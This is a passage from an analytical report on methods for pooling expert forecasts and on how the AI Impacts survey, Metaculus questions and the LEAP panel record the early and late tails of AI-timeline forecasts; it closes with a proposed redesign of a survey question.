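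Taylor and Meng also review tests on electricity prices, some of which favour the linear pool and others quantile averaging. The findings probably conflict because professional economists forecasting next year's growth work from much the same data, whereas Cooke's experts often disagreed so strongly that their intervals didn't overlap.

### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by raising its odds to a power *a* greater than 1. Two forecasters who start at 50% and see independent evidence might each arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 80%, and extremizing that average with *a* = 2 gives the correct 94%. If both forecasters had seen the same evidence, 80% would be correct and extremizing would make the pooled forecast overconfident.

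The general reason, according to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, is that when forecasters use different information accurately, a method whose answer always lies between their lowest and highest answers can't make full use of what they know. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) add that random error pulls an average towards 50%, because an answer near 0% or 100% can be off by more in the direction of 50% than in the other direction.

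The main evidence for extremizing comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used the answers of more than 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions and found that an extremized geometric mean of odds beat several common methods. These questions resolved soon enough for the researchers to estimate the extremizing parameter *a* from the results. Tournament organisers tended to avoid events that seemed very unlikely, so these results provide little evidence about tails.

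For rare events, extremizing can move the combined forecast in the wrong direction. If a milestone has a base rate of 1% and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 5%, each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 5.2. Combining the evidence gives 22%. Extremizing 5% with *a* = 2 gives 0.3%, because the formula moves probabilities away from 50% instead of away from the base rate. Transformative AI has no agreed base rate, and its forecasters share much of their evidence, since they read the same benchmark results and one another's forecasts. Organisers should therefore leave small probabilities of early arrival as they are.

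### Noise or rival models

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that when past results can't settle whether to use quantile averaging or a linear pool, the choice should depend on why the forecasts differ. Quantile averaging is suitable if the forecasters are all describing one distribution with random errors, and the linear pool if they are describing different possible futures.

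In one study, four models simulated an epidemic in a population of 1,000. Two assumed that immunity fades and two assumed that it lasts. If immunity fades, the year's total is likely to be either 500 to 1,000 cases or 1,500 to 2,000. Quantile averaging produced a peak between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that is unlikely under either assumption. The linear pool kept the real peaks and scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes.

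The models disagreed much less about the number of cases in the worst week, because that week comes before immunity has time to fade. For that number, quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' assumptions.

*A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* describes a system that calibrates several weather models separately, then combines their distributions by averaging quantiles. Its developers chose this method because a weighted mixture of the distributions came out too wide.

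Two forecasters of AI who extrapolate the same trend in computing power but read slightly different figures from the data resemble those weather models. If one gets 2034 and the other 2036, averaging their dates is sensible. But if one expects AI to automate its own research within a few years and the other expects chip and electricity shortages to hold it back for decades, a date halfway between their forecasts may fit neither theory. Most of the largest disagreements about transformative AI are of this second kind, so the linear pool is the better default.

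A panel can contain both kinds of disagreement. Howerton and colleagues point out that forecasts may fall into groups with similar assumptions, which would call for one method within groups and another between them. An organiser could average quantiles within each group and then combine the groups with a linear pool, but would still have to use judgement to choose the weights. If nine panellists share A's view and one shares B's, weighting by headcount gives a 76% chance of arrival before 2032, while weighting the two groups equally gives 42%.

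The linear pool also keeps mistakes. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* warns that equal weights make it vulnerable to uninformed or malicious forecasters. In a panel of ten, a member who misreads the question and assigns a 50% probability to arrival within a year adds 5 percentage points to the pooled probability. Trimming would remove that answer but also a well-founded minority view, so a discussion round like IDEA's is a better safeguard.

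Organisers must also collect enough detail about each forecaster's distribution to pool it. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, study how to combine several experts' intervals into a single best estimate of a quantity with known limits. If the experts give only 80% intervals, no rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the middle of the possible range, even when the experts are honest and calibrated. A linear pool also needs more than the two endpoints of each interval, because otherwise the analyst must invent the shape of every tail.

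If an organiser can't tell whether forecasters disagree because of noise or because they hold rival models, Howerton and colleagues suggest checking whether the decision changes with the method used to combine the forecasts. If a precaution is worth taking when the chance of arrival before 2032 is above 2%, it would be justified under the linear pool of A and B, the logarithmic pool and the geometric mean of odds, but not under quantile averaging.

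## Surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks published AI researchers when machines will reach various milestones. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its most quoted forecast, from the 2023 round, is a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047. The organisers calculated that date by asking each respondent for three numbers, fitting a curve to each set of three, and averaging the curves. Each of these steps can change the tails of the forecast.

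### The respondents and their questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of the people contacted replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply. Those who did reply expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so the forecast dates might have been a little earlier if more people had replied.

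The survey uses two definitions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Under both definitions, respondents should consider feasibility rather than adoption, and ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

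The survey also has two formats. Half the respondents see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and give the probability that the milestone will arrive within each. The organisers assign formats and milestones at random, so differences between the groups come from the questions and not from the people. Tom Adamczewski lists the raw answers in a reanalysis for AI Impacts. These are the medians for 2023:

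| Milestone | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The chance of human-level AI within 20 years is 50% in the top left cell and 2% in the bottom right.

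Earlier rounds used almost the same questions. The 50% date for all tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, then to 2047 in 2023. The 10% date moved only from 2029 to 2027 between 2022 and 2023. For all occupations, the 50% date was earlier in 2023 than in 2016, but the 10% date was later. The 50% date can therefore move closer without the early tail growing.

AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered it in December 2024, and that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. He gives this as an example of how few people foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics. Adamczewski's reanalysis covers the 2023 round, so readers can trace how the answers from that round became the headline result.

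### Naming years or naming probabilities

For all tasks, the median respondent put the 50% point at 20 years when naming years and at 40 years when naming probabilities. Linear interpolation between the points in the table puts the chance of arrival after more than 40 years at 23% for respondents who named years, compared with 50% for those who named probabilities.

For all occupations, the median respondent who named years put the 50% point at 70 years, while the median respondent who named probabilities gave a 10% chance within 50 years. The two answers could belong to the same forecast, but a straight line between the first group's 10% and 50% points gives about 23% within 50 years, more than twice the second group's figure.

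The same gap appears for single occupations. Respondents asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073 gave a median of 90%. Among respondents asked instead for the year in which the probability would reach 90%, more than 85% named a year before 2073.

After fitting and averaging the curves for all tasks, Grace and colleagues found a 50% date 17 years away in one format and 34 years away in the other. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The combined curve is wider than the curve for either format, and some of the extra width comes from the wording of the questions rather than uncertainty about AI.

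Overprecision doesn't explain this gap well. In both formats, the median respondent's 50% point for all tasks is four times as far away as the 10% point (20 years versus 5 in one format, 40 versus 10 in the other). On a log scale, the two groups are equally uncertain between those two points but centre their forecasts on different dates.

Forecasts that have since resolved might show which format is more accurate, but the comparison would favor formats that produce earlier dates, because most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Those formats would score better whether or not they help people express what they believe.

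### Tasks or occupations

The published 50% dates are 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, while the 10% dates are much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. The later dates for occupations are strange, because an occupation seems to be either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should already be automatable or close to it. Yet the 50% dates were more than 60 years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds.

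Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents reach the question about occupations after being asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after being asked to name an occupation that will be among the last automated. Thinking through hard cases may make full automation seem further off. Respondents may also associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may forecast when employers will adopt AI despite being told not to.

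In their review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues make the last of these misreadings when they describe the occupations milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists writing about the survey can read the question that way, some respondents probably did too. Part of the late tail for occupations may therefore reflect how slowly respondents expect firms and governments to change, although the question is only about capability.

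Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He recommends pooling the answers to the two questions into a single headline, because people will otherwise pick whichever result suits them. But pooling also hides the largest wording effect in the survey from anyone who reads only the headline.

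### Fitting a curve to three points

The organisers then turn each respondent's three points into a full distribution by fitting a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero. The curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through any two of the points but usually not all three.

The fitting procedure minimizes the sum of squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. When no curve fits well, the result tends to match two points closely and the third poorly. In the worst fits that Adamczewski examined, the poorly matched point was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%.

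This can happen because squared gaps, like the Brier score, penalize an error near 100% no more than an equally large error near 50%. Adamczewski recommends a logarithmic penalty, which is about 26 times as large for this misfit as for turning 50% into 60%.

These errors have little effect on the published average, which hardly changed when Adamczewski tried the logarithmic penalty, several other standard curves, and flexible curves that pass through all three points. He says he doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that bad fits are a minority. If 15% of respondents each lost ten percentage points of late probability, the average would lose only 1.5 points. That is a small change in the middle of the distribution, but it would halve a tail that held 3%.

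The choice of curve matters more for respondents who put most of their probability after the last date they were asked about. A respondent who gave the median probabilities for all occupations would have answered 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50, without saying how the other 90% is spread after that. A gamma curve through the last two points reaches 50% after about 160 years and 90% after about 370. A lognormal curve through them reaches 50% after about 230 years and 90% after about 1,050. Both curves give less than 1% for the first ten years, so the answers don't indicate which is better.

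### Averages and medians

The organisers combine the fitted curves by averaging the probabilities for each year, which is a linear pool. Adamczewski takes the median probability instead. The effect of this choice on the early tail is visible in the raw answers, before any curve fitting.

| Respondents who gave probabilities | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
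| All tasks within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| All tasks within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| All occupations within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| All occupations within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| All occupations within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

At least half the respondents gave a 0% chance that all occupations would be automated within ten years, so the average of 6% comes entirely from the others. Someone who would prepare for this if the chance were above 2% would prepare if they used the average, but not if they used the median of 0%.

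Adamczewski's summary of the fitted curves compares his preferred analysis with the earlier one:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Unlike the other rows, the last row pools the milestones, uses a different type of curve and takes the median instead of the average. (Adamczewski's dates also come from his own code, so his 50% date for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.) The type of curve makes little difference, and simple arithmetic separates the effects of the other two changes.

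Taking the median of the pooled answers instead of the average lowers the estimated chance of both early and late arrival. By 2047, the average forecast gives a 50% chance for tasks and more than 10% for occupations, so an equal-weight average of the two is at least 30%. The median doesn't reach 20% until 2048. By 2103, the average forecasts are still below 80% for tasks and below 50% for occupations, so their equal-weight average is below 65%, which leaves more than a 35% chance of later arrival. The median has reached 80% by then, which leaves a 20% chance.

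For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median gives later dates than the average at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, so its distribution is more concentrated. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. The survey's respondents seem to disagree about how AI will develop, not merely about how to read the same data, which favours the organisers' average.

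The average is less useful for late dates. It doesn't reach 80% for occupations until 2843, more than 800 years after the survey, because a minority of respondents gave extremely late dates or no date at all. Half the respondents were asked about periods of no more than 50 years, and even among those who named years, 85% put their 90% date within 500 years. The year 2843 is better read as a sign that more than a fifth of the probability has no useful date.

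### Disagreement and answers of 0% and 100%

The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. The band became thinner in 2023 because the sample was larger, although the forecasts had not converged. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

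In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for full automation by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. For the automation of all occupations, answers for years around the end of this century cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average of 50% for such a year is close to very few respondents' answers.

Respondents seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when AI would be able to do all tasks. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". Yet estimates of the time until a 50% chance of this ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th. Researchers who wrongly believe that their colleagues agree with them have one fewer reason to give a wide range.

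Many respondents also typed exactly 0% or 100%. At least 15% of them gave a 0% chance that all occupations would be automatable within 50 years. More than a quarter gave a 100% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. Taken literally, these answers mean that no evidence could change these respondents' minds.

Few respondents who enter 0% can mean it literally. Some may be rounding, since a person whose estimate is 0.3% may think the form requires a whole number. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in the FAQ that many entries of 0% and 1% might be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent, but that this doesn't affect the median and hardly affects the average. She is right about both, but rounding 0.3% down to 0% erases the information that a reader interested in the tail needs, and no later analysis can recover it.

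Other zeros may mean "never". A respondent who thinks that some occupations will always need a person would answer 0% for every period. Three zeros contain no information about timing, and any gamma curve that starts late enough fits them almost perfectly. In the other format, the same respondent has to type a number of years, which may explain some of the enormous answers that raise the average wait to hundreds of thousands of years.

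An answer of 100% is harder to explain as rounding when the question is about a date decades away. To round up to 100%, the respondent would have to put the combined chance of a war, a ban, a long stall in research and a mistaken view of the technology below half a percent. Certainty is a little more defensible on the question about tasks, which is conditional on no major disruption to science, but the question about salespeople has no such condition. Many of these answers probably reflect the overprecision that psychologists find in the laboratory.

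### The organisers' defence

AI Impacts replies that it uses several wordings on purpose. Earlier rounds showed that answers depend on the wording, so the organisers kept every version to measure and report the effect. Before launching the survey, they also asked test respondents to think aloud about what each question meant. They concede that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that experts who differ this much must be fairly inaccurate on average, although their combined judgement might still be good.

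Grace defends such forecasts against critics who say that AI researchers have no valid basis for them. She argues that policy relies on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, since a decision to speed up or regulate a technology assumes something about the size of its benefits and harms. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision, but she advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates that call for closer study.

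Keeping the questions constant makes changes in the forecasts over time more trustworthy than the dates themselves. In 2023, even the format that produces later forecasts gave a 50% date for all tasks that was 34 years away, compared with 37 years away in the combined 2022 forecast. The difference between formats therefore can't explain the whole shift, but it does limit what anyone can conclude from the dates. Giving the formats equal weight is fair when nobody knows which is better, but it is not evidence that the truth lies between them.

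There is no similar argument for using the gamma curve. Adamczewski notes that none of the earlier analyses justified it, and he knows of no strong argument for fitting any particular family of curves to these answers. The gamma curve has little effect on the average, so results would remain largely comparable across the series if it were replaced.

### Probabilities below 10%

The survey doesn't ask for a 1% quantile. Some respondents give the year by which a milestone reaches a stated probability, and the lowest probability they are given is 10%. Others give the probability of a milestone within a stated period, and for these two milestones the shortest period is ten years. Anything the published curves imply about the next two years therefore comes from the shape of the gamma distribution.

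The median respondent who named years for all tasks gave a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. A gamma curve through these points gives a 2.8% chance within two years and reaches 1% after 12 months. It also fits the respondent's third answer well, reaching 90% after about 52 years, compared with the 50 the respondent gave. A lognormal curve through the same two points gives 1.7% within two years and reaches 1% after 19 months. If a precaution is worth taking only when the two-year chance is above 2%, the gamma curve would justify it but the lognormal curve would not.

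The lognormal curve fits the 90% answer badly, reaching that level at year 80 instead of year 50, but even a good fit there would not be evidence about the first two years. The respondent's 10% could be spread evenly over the first five years, which implies a 4% chance within two years. It could also fall entirely in the fourth and fifth years, perhaps because nobody could finish the necessary data centres sooner, which implies a 0% chance within two years. A larger sample would give a more precise average but wouldn't help choose between these readings, because respondents would still be answering the same three questions.

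## Question design on forecasting panels and platforms

Forecasting platforms and standing panels repeatedly question the same people and score their answers as outcomes become known. This requires rules about what forecasters can enter and how each question will resolve. Any of these rules can remove tail probability that a forecaster meant to give.

### General AI on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. It combines forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent ones more weight. Its main question on general AI is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires a single system to meet several criteria, including reliably passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send text, images and audio. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has an easier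 standard.

| Question and date of forecast | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | After 2199, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 2.7% |
| General AI, February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 1.7% |
| General AI, mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | not given |
| Weakly general AI, September 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | May 2030 | 2.2% |
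| Weakly general AI, mid-2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 | not given |

By mid-2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive. Their median date had moved from April 2030 to October 2033 during 2025, and then most of the way back. The lower quartile was late March 2028, which means a 25% chance of arrival before then, but the quartiles don't show how much of that probability falls in the first few months.

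### Bounds, deadlines and "never"

Each Metaculus question about a date or quantity has a range, and forecasters can put probability beyond an open bound but not a closed one. In February 2025 the general AI question had a closed lower bound and an open upper bound in late December 2199. Closing the lower bound did no harm, because nobody had announced such a system before the question opened.

Metaculus introduced open bounds in *Numerical question updates*, which explains that any date past the upper bound earns the same points and can count as "never". At first, forecasters couldn't directly enter the probability of an outcome past the bound, so the software calculated it from the part of their curve beyond that point. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform scores an outcome outside the range like the answer to a yes-or-no question. A forecaster who expects general AI in 2250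 and one who thinks it impossible therefore give the same answer and get the same score.

A question whose range ends earlier leaves out more of the tail. The invented forecaster whose median for transformative AI is the start of 2037 puts 0.9% of their probability after 2199 and 5% after 2100. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its range ends in 2100, and it reports an expected year of 2036. If every later date counted as 2100, the invented forecaster's average date would move from 2047 to 2044.

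Some quantities have a natural limit. Metaculus asked forecasters for the highest score on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark before 2027, and a closed bound at 100% would exclude no possible score. A bound matters more for the number of months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. The median answer is 28 months and the 75% quantile is 117, so a range that stopped at ten years would cut off almost a quarter of the probability. Outcomes do fall outside ranges, as happened with a question about US core inflation in 2021, where the true figure was above the upper bound of 6.5%.

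Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends an open bound if there is even a small chance of a value outside the range, and a range no wider than necessary. These recommendations are compatible because an open bound keeps the tail's total probability even when the range is narrow, although it doesn't keep the tail's shape.

A yes-or-no question with a deadline records only the probability that an event will happen by that date. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim during 2025 to have developed general AI. The other 99% covered all remaining outcomes, including a claim in January 2026, a claim in 2090 and no claim ever. Such questions can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline, which could reward forecasters for starting high and lowering their answer later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the question's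 full planned duration, with a score of zero for the time after an early resolution.

### What forecasters can enter

On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%. The community gives a 0.5% chance that mind uploading will happen before general AI. A forecaster who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 has to enter at least 0.1%, which is a hundred times too high. The lower limit doesn't change the median unless about half the forecasters are at it, but it would raise an average.

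For questions about dates, Metaculus stores each forecast as 201 points on a cumulative curve, which divide the range into 200 steps. It requires a probability of at least 0.005% in every step and at least 0.1% beyond each open bound, and allows no more than 20% in one step. Because of these minimums, the community prediction on the weakly general AI question still gave a 0.1% chance in September 2025 that such a system had appeared before March 2020.

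The minimum also forces forecasters to put probability on late dates, even ones they have ruled out. If the general AI question's range starts when the question opened and has equal steps, each step covers about 11 months. A forecaster who is certain that general AI will arrive before 2040 must still put 0.9% between 2040 and the end of 2199, and 0.1% after that. The maximum limits the probability forecasters can put on early dates. Someone who gives a 50% chance to arrival within the next six months can enter at most 20% for each 11-month step. Shorter steps in the early years would reduce this problem.

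The controls can distort a forecast more than the limits do. Forecasters adjust a bell curve with a slider, and Metaculus lets them combine up to four curves with different weights. The invented forecaster has quartiles 4.5 and 22.5 years away and sees a 5% chance of waiting more than 72 years. A single logistic curve through those quartiles loses most of this late tail, giving the long wait a 0.08% chance, and puts 16% of the probability in the past. A normal curve would give the long wait less than 0.001%, and Metaculus chose logistic curves for their fatter tails. Adding a second curve with a weight of 15%, centred on 2087 and with its middle half spanning 44 years, brings the chance of the long wait back to about 5%.

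### Conditions

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) ever arrives at 80% to 90%, because a catastrophe might prevent it. Adding "assuming no catastrophe" to a question excludes this possibility. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 15%, the condition removes 15 percentage points from the late tail and scales up the rest, so a 10% chance of arrival by some early date becomes 11.8%.

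In *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), Metaculus asks forecasters when the last human would die. The median forecast is March 2046, with quartiles in 2032 and 2101. The question has no "never" option and doesn't need one, because it is conditional on extinction before 2300. The median therefore doesn't measure how likely extinction is, which requires a separate question.

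Conditions also affect forecasters' incentives. Metaculus annuls a conditional question if its condition fails, and nobody receives a score. Forecasters can therefore ignore every future in which the condition fails. This is the purpose of a conditional question, but it means their answers can't supply the probability that the condition holds.

### Definitions that resolve too early or never

A system can meet a question's criteria without having the effects that readers care about. In a discussion titled *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, one commenter warned that a single system could complete the four required tasks without being able to automate all human work. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to transformative AI by 2030 and another 15% to a system that meets the criteria but isn't transformative. The forecaster should enter 25%, and readers who treat that as the chance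 of transformative AI will overestimate the early tail by a factor of 2.5.

The general AI question can also resolve if the system's developer credibly states that the system meets the criteria. Metaculus now advises question writers not to make a resolution depend on what someone says, because people under pressure choose vague words. An AI company might instead be motivated to announce success early.

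*Best practices for question writing* gives examples of other mismatches. A question about when 100% of jobs will be automatable could have a much later answer than one about 99.999%, because of a few odd jobs such as underwater basket weaving. The late tail of a forecast on the 100% question would then contain little information about the economy. The answer to a question about a superhuman Angry Birds player may depend mainly on whether anyone bothers to build one.

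Some definitions stop working before a question resolves. One of the four criteria for weakly general AI refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, that is the hardest of the four, and the contest no longer runs. The criterion accepts an equivalent test, so the question can still resolve, but somebody will have to decide which tests are equivalent. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) had no such alternative, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" in 2025, so nobody received a score. Only five people had forecast it, and more than three years after 20 October 2021, their combined forecast still gave a 10.4% chance that the medal would be awarded before that date.

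In September 2025, forecasters gave a 2.2% chance that weakly general AI would not arrive before 2200. The figure for general AI seven months earlier was lower, at 1.7%, even though the weaker system should come first. The different forecasters and dates could explain this, but forecasters may also have doubted that the easier question would ever resolve, because its definition is unsettled.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

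The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the members monthly until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

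For an uncertain quantity, the panel's experts give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. When asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert gave 9% as the 25% quantile and 18% as the 50% quantile. The researchers also construct a distribution for each expert and pool these to show what the average expert predicts. Across all such questions, experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation in the pooled forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounts for 51%. If these are shares of the variance, the pooled standard deviation is about 1.4 times what it would be from the experts' own uncertainty alone.

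The pooled distribution therefore keeps disagreement that a median would hide. However, half of each expert's probability lies below the 25% quantile or above the 75% quantile, and the researchers have to assume how it is spread. As with the curves in a SHELF workshop, very different tails can fit the same three answers. Most of the panel's headline figures are medians of the experts' 50% quantiles, which leave out both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

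In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

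Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. Experts and superforecasters both put the probability at 80%. The median expert's date was 2050, with 25% and 75% quantiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

| Outcome | If it happens before 2100 | Without that condition |
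|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| After 2065, or never | 25% | 40% |
| After 2100, or never | 0% | 20% |

The last column is the product of the experts' median answers to the two parts, which is only approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Linear interpolation between the points puts the middle half of the unconditional distribution between about 2042 and 2091. The middle half of the conditional distribution runs from 2039 to 2065, so the condition nearly halves the range.

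The definition can also delay the date. A system that did all the work at six times the cost of human labour wouldn't count, and neither would a cheaper one until most panelists had accepted it. The panel may not exist by then, since its surveys are due to end in 2028. The lowest published quantile is 25%, so the results don't show how much probability the experts put on the next two years.

### The three-scenario dispute

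LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can write respectable short stories. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

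The average expert's answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first reported these as the chances of each scenario. Yarrow Bouchard raised three objections in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

Bouchard's main complaint was that no scenario had less progress than the slow one, which Bouchard considered close to AGI. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had to assign that probability to the slow scenario, and the label "slow" might have led others to treat substantial progress as the minimum. Bouchard proposed a lowest scenario with little or no progress. Bouchard cited Metaculus forecasters' expectation that a reliable household robot would not arrive until mid-2032 as evidence that the slow scenario was too ambitious.

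One of the report's authors replied that the question was about which scenario would be "best matching". Every possible future matches one of the three scenarios better than the others, so the slow scenario includes stagnation and the rapid scenario includes anything faster. The author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that a fuller list of scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. The question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities, and the author would not use it to form a view about them. Other LEAP questions cover a wider range. In one, panelists predict how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a scale that goes up to the rise of humans.

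The reply addresses the objection that the question leaves out some futures, but not the objection that the options influence the answers. Like extra bins on a form, a fourth option for stagnation might have drawn probability from the other three. Bouchard pointed out that measuring such an effect takes at least two versions of the question. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected, so stagnation now looks less likely than it did in 2025, but without a separate option for it, the question would still have hidden how much probability forecasters gave it.

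The second objection was that the institute had dropped the words "best matching" when it announced the results. An expert who expects no further progress would choose the slow scenario as the best match, but would deny that it will happen as described. The author agreed and promised to restore the qualification.

The third objection was more serious. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard compared this with an election forecast, in which a predicted 55% share of the vote is not a 55% chance of winning.

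Two experts can both answer 23% for rapid progress while holding different beliefs. One is sure that 23% of panelists will choose it. The other sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Under the institute's squared-error score, 23% is the best answer for both. Yet the first expert gives no chance to a world in which most panelists see rapid progress, and the second gives it 23%, so readers can't recover the size of that tail from the experts' answers.

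The author defended the format as a way to reward accuracy when people may still disagree in 2030 about what happened, much as reciprocal scoring does. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't make a vote share a probability. The institute changed its wording after further argument, in which another forum writer, titotal, supported Bouchard's position. By early December 2025 the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question correctly but can't show how respondents had understood it. At least one panelist later admitted misreading the question.

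The forecasting company Good Judgment made a milder complaint about the summary of a later LEAP survey in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), objecting that the institute's blog post on when AI would beat a forecasting benchmark lost the nuance of the full report.

### A version that keeps both tails

LEAP's question about AGI could keep its definition and still record much more of each forecaster's distribution. A revised version might read:

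1. What is the probability that such a system will exist by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100? Include futures with wars, bans and disasters. You may enter any probability, such as 0.02%.
2. How much of the remaining probability is for a first arrival after 2100, and how much is for no arrival ever?
3. Each January, a named committee will decide by majority vote whether such a system existed at the end of the previous year. If the committee closes, a named successor will take over.

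The invented forecaster would answer the first part as follows.

| By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% |
| 2028 | 9% |
| 2030 | 22% |
| 2040 | 61% |
| 2060 | 85% |
| 2100 | 95% |

The other 5% would go to the second part. In the original format, the same forecaster would give a 95% chance of arrival before 2100, with a conditional median of 2036 and conditional quartiles of 2031 and 2046. Those answers give the total probability in the late tail but not the 9% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, which an analyst would have to guess by fitting a curve.

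The listed dates could still influence the answers, so the organisers should give half the panel a different set, such as 2029, 2035 and 2050, and compare the two curves. They should also publish both the mean and the median probability for each date. They could score the 2027 answers in January 2028, while the panel is still running.

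## Forecasts of catastrophe and of economic impact

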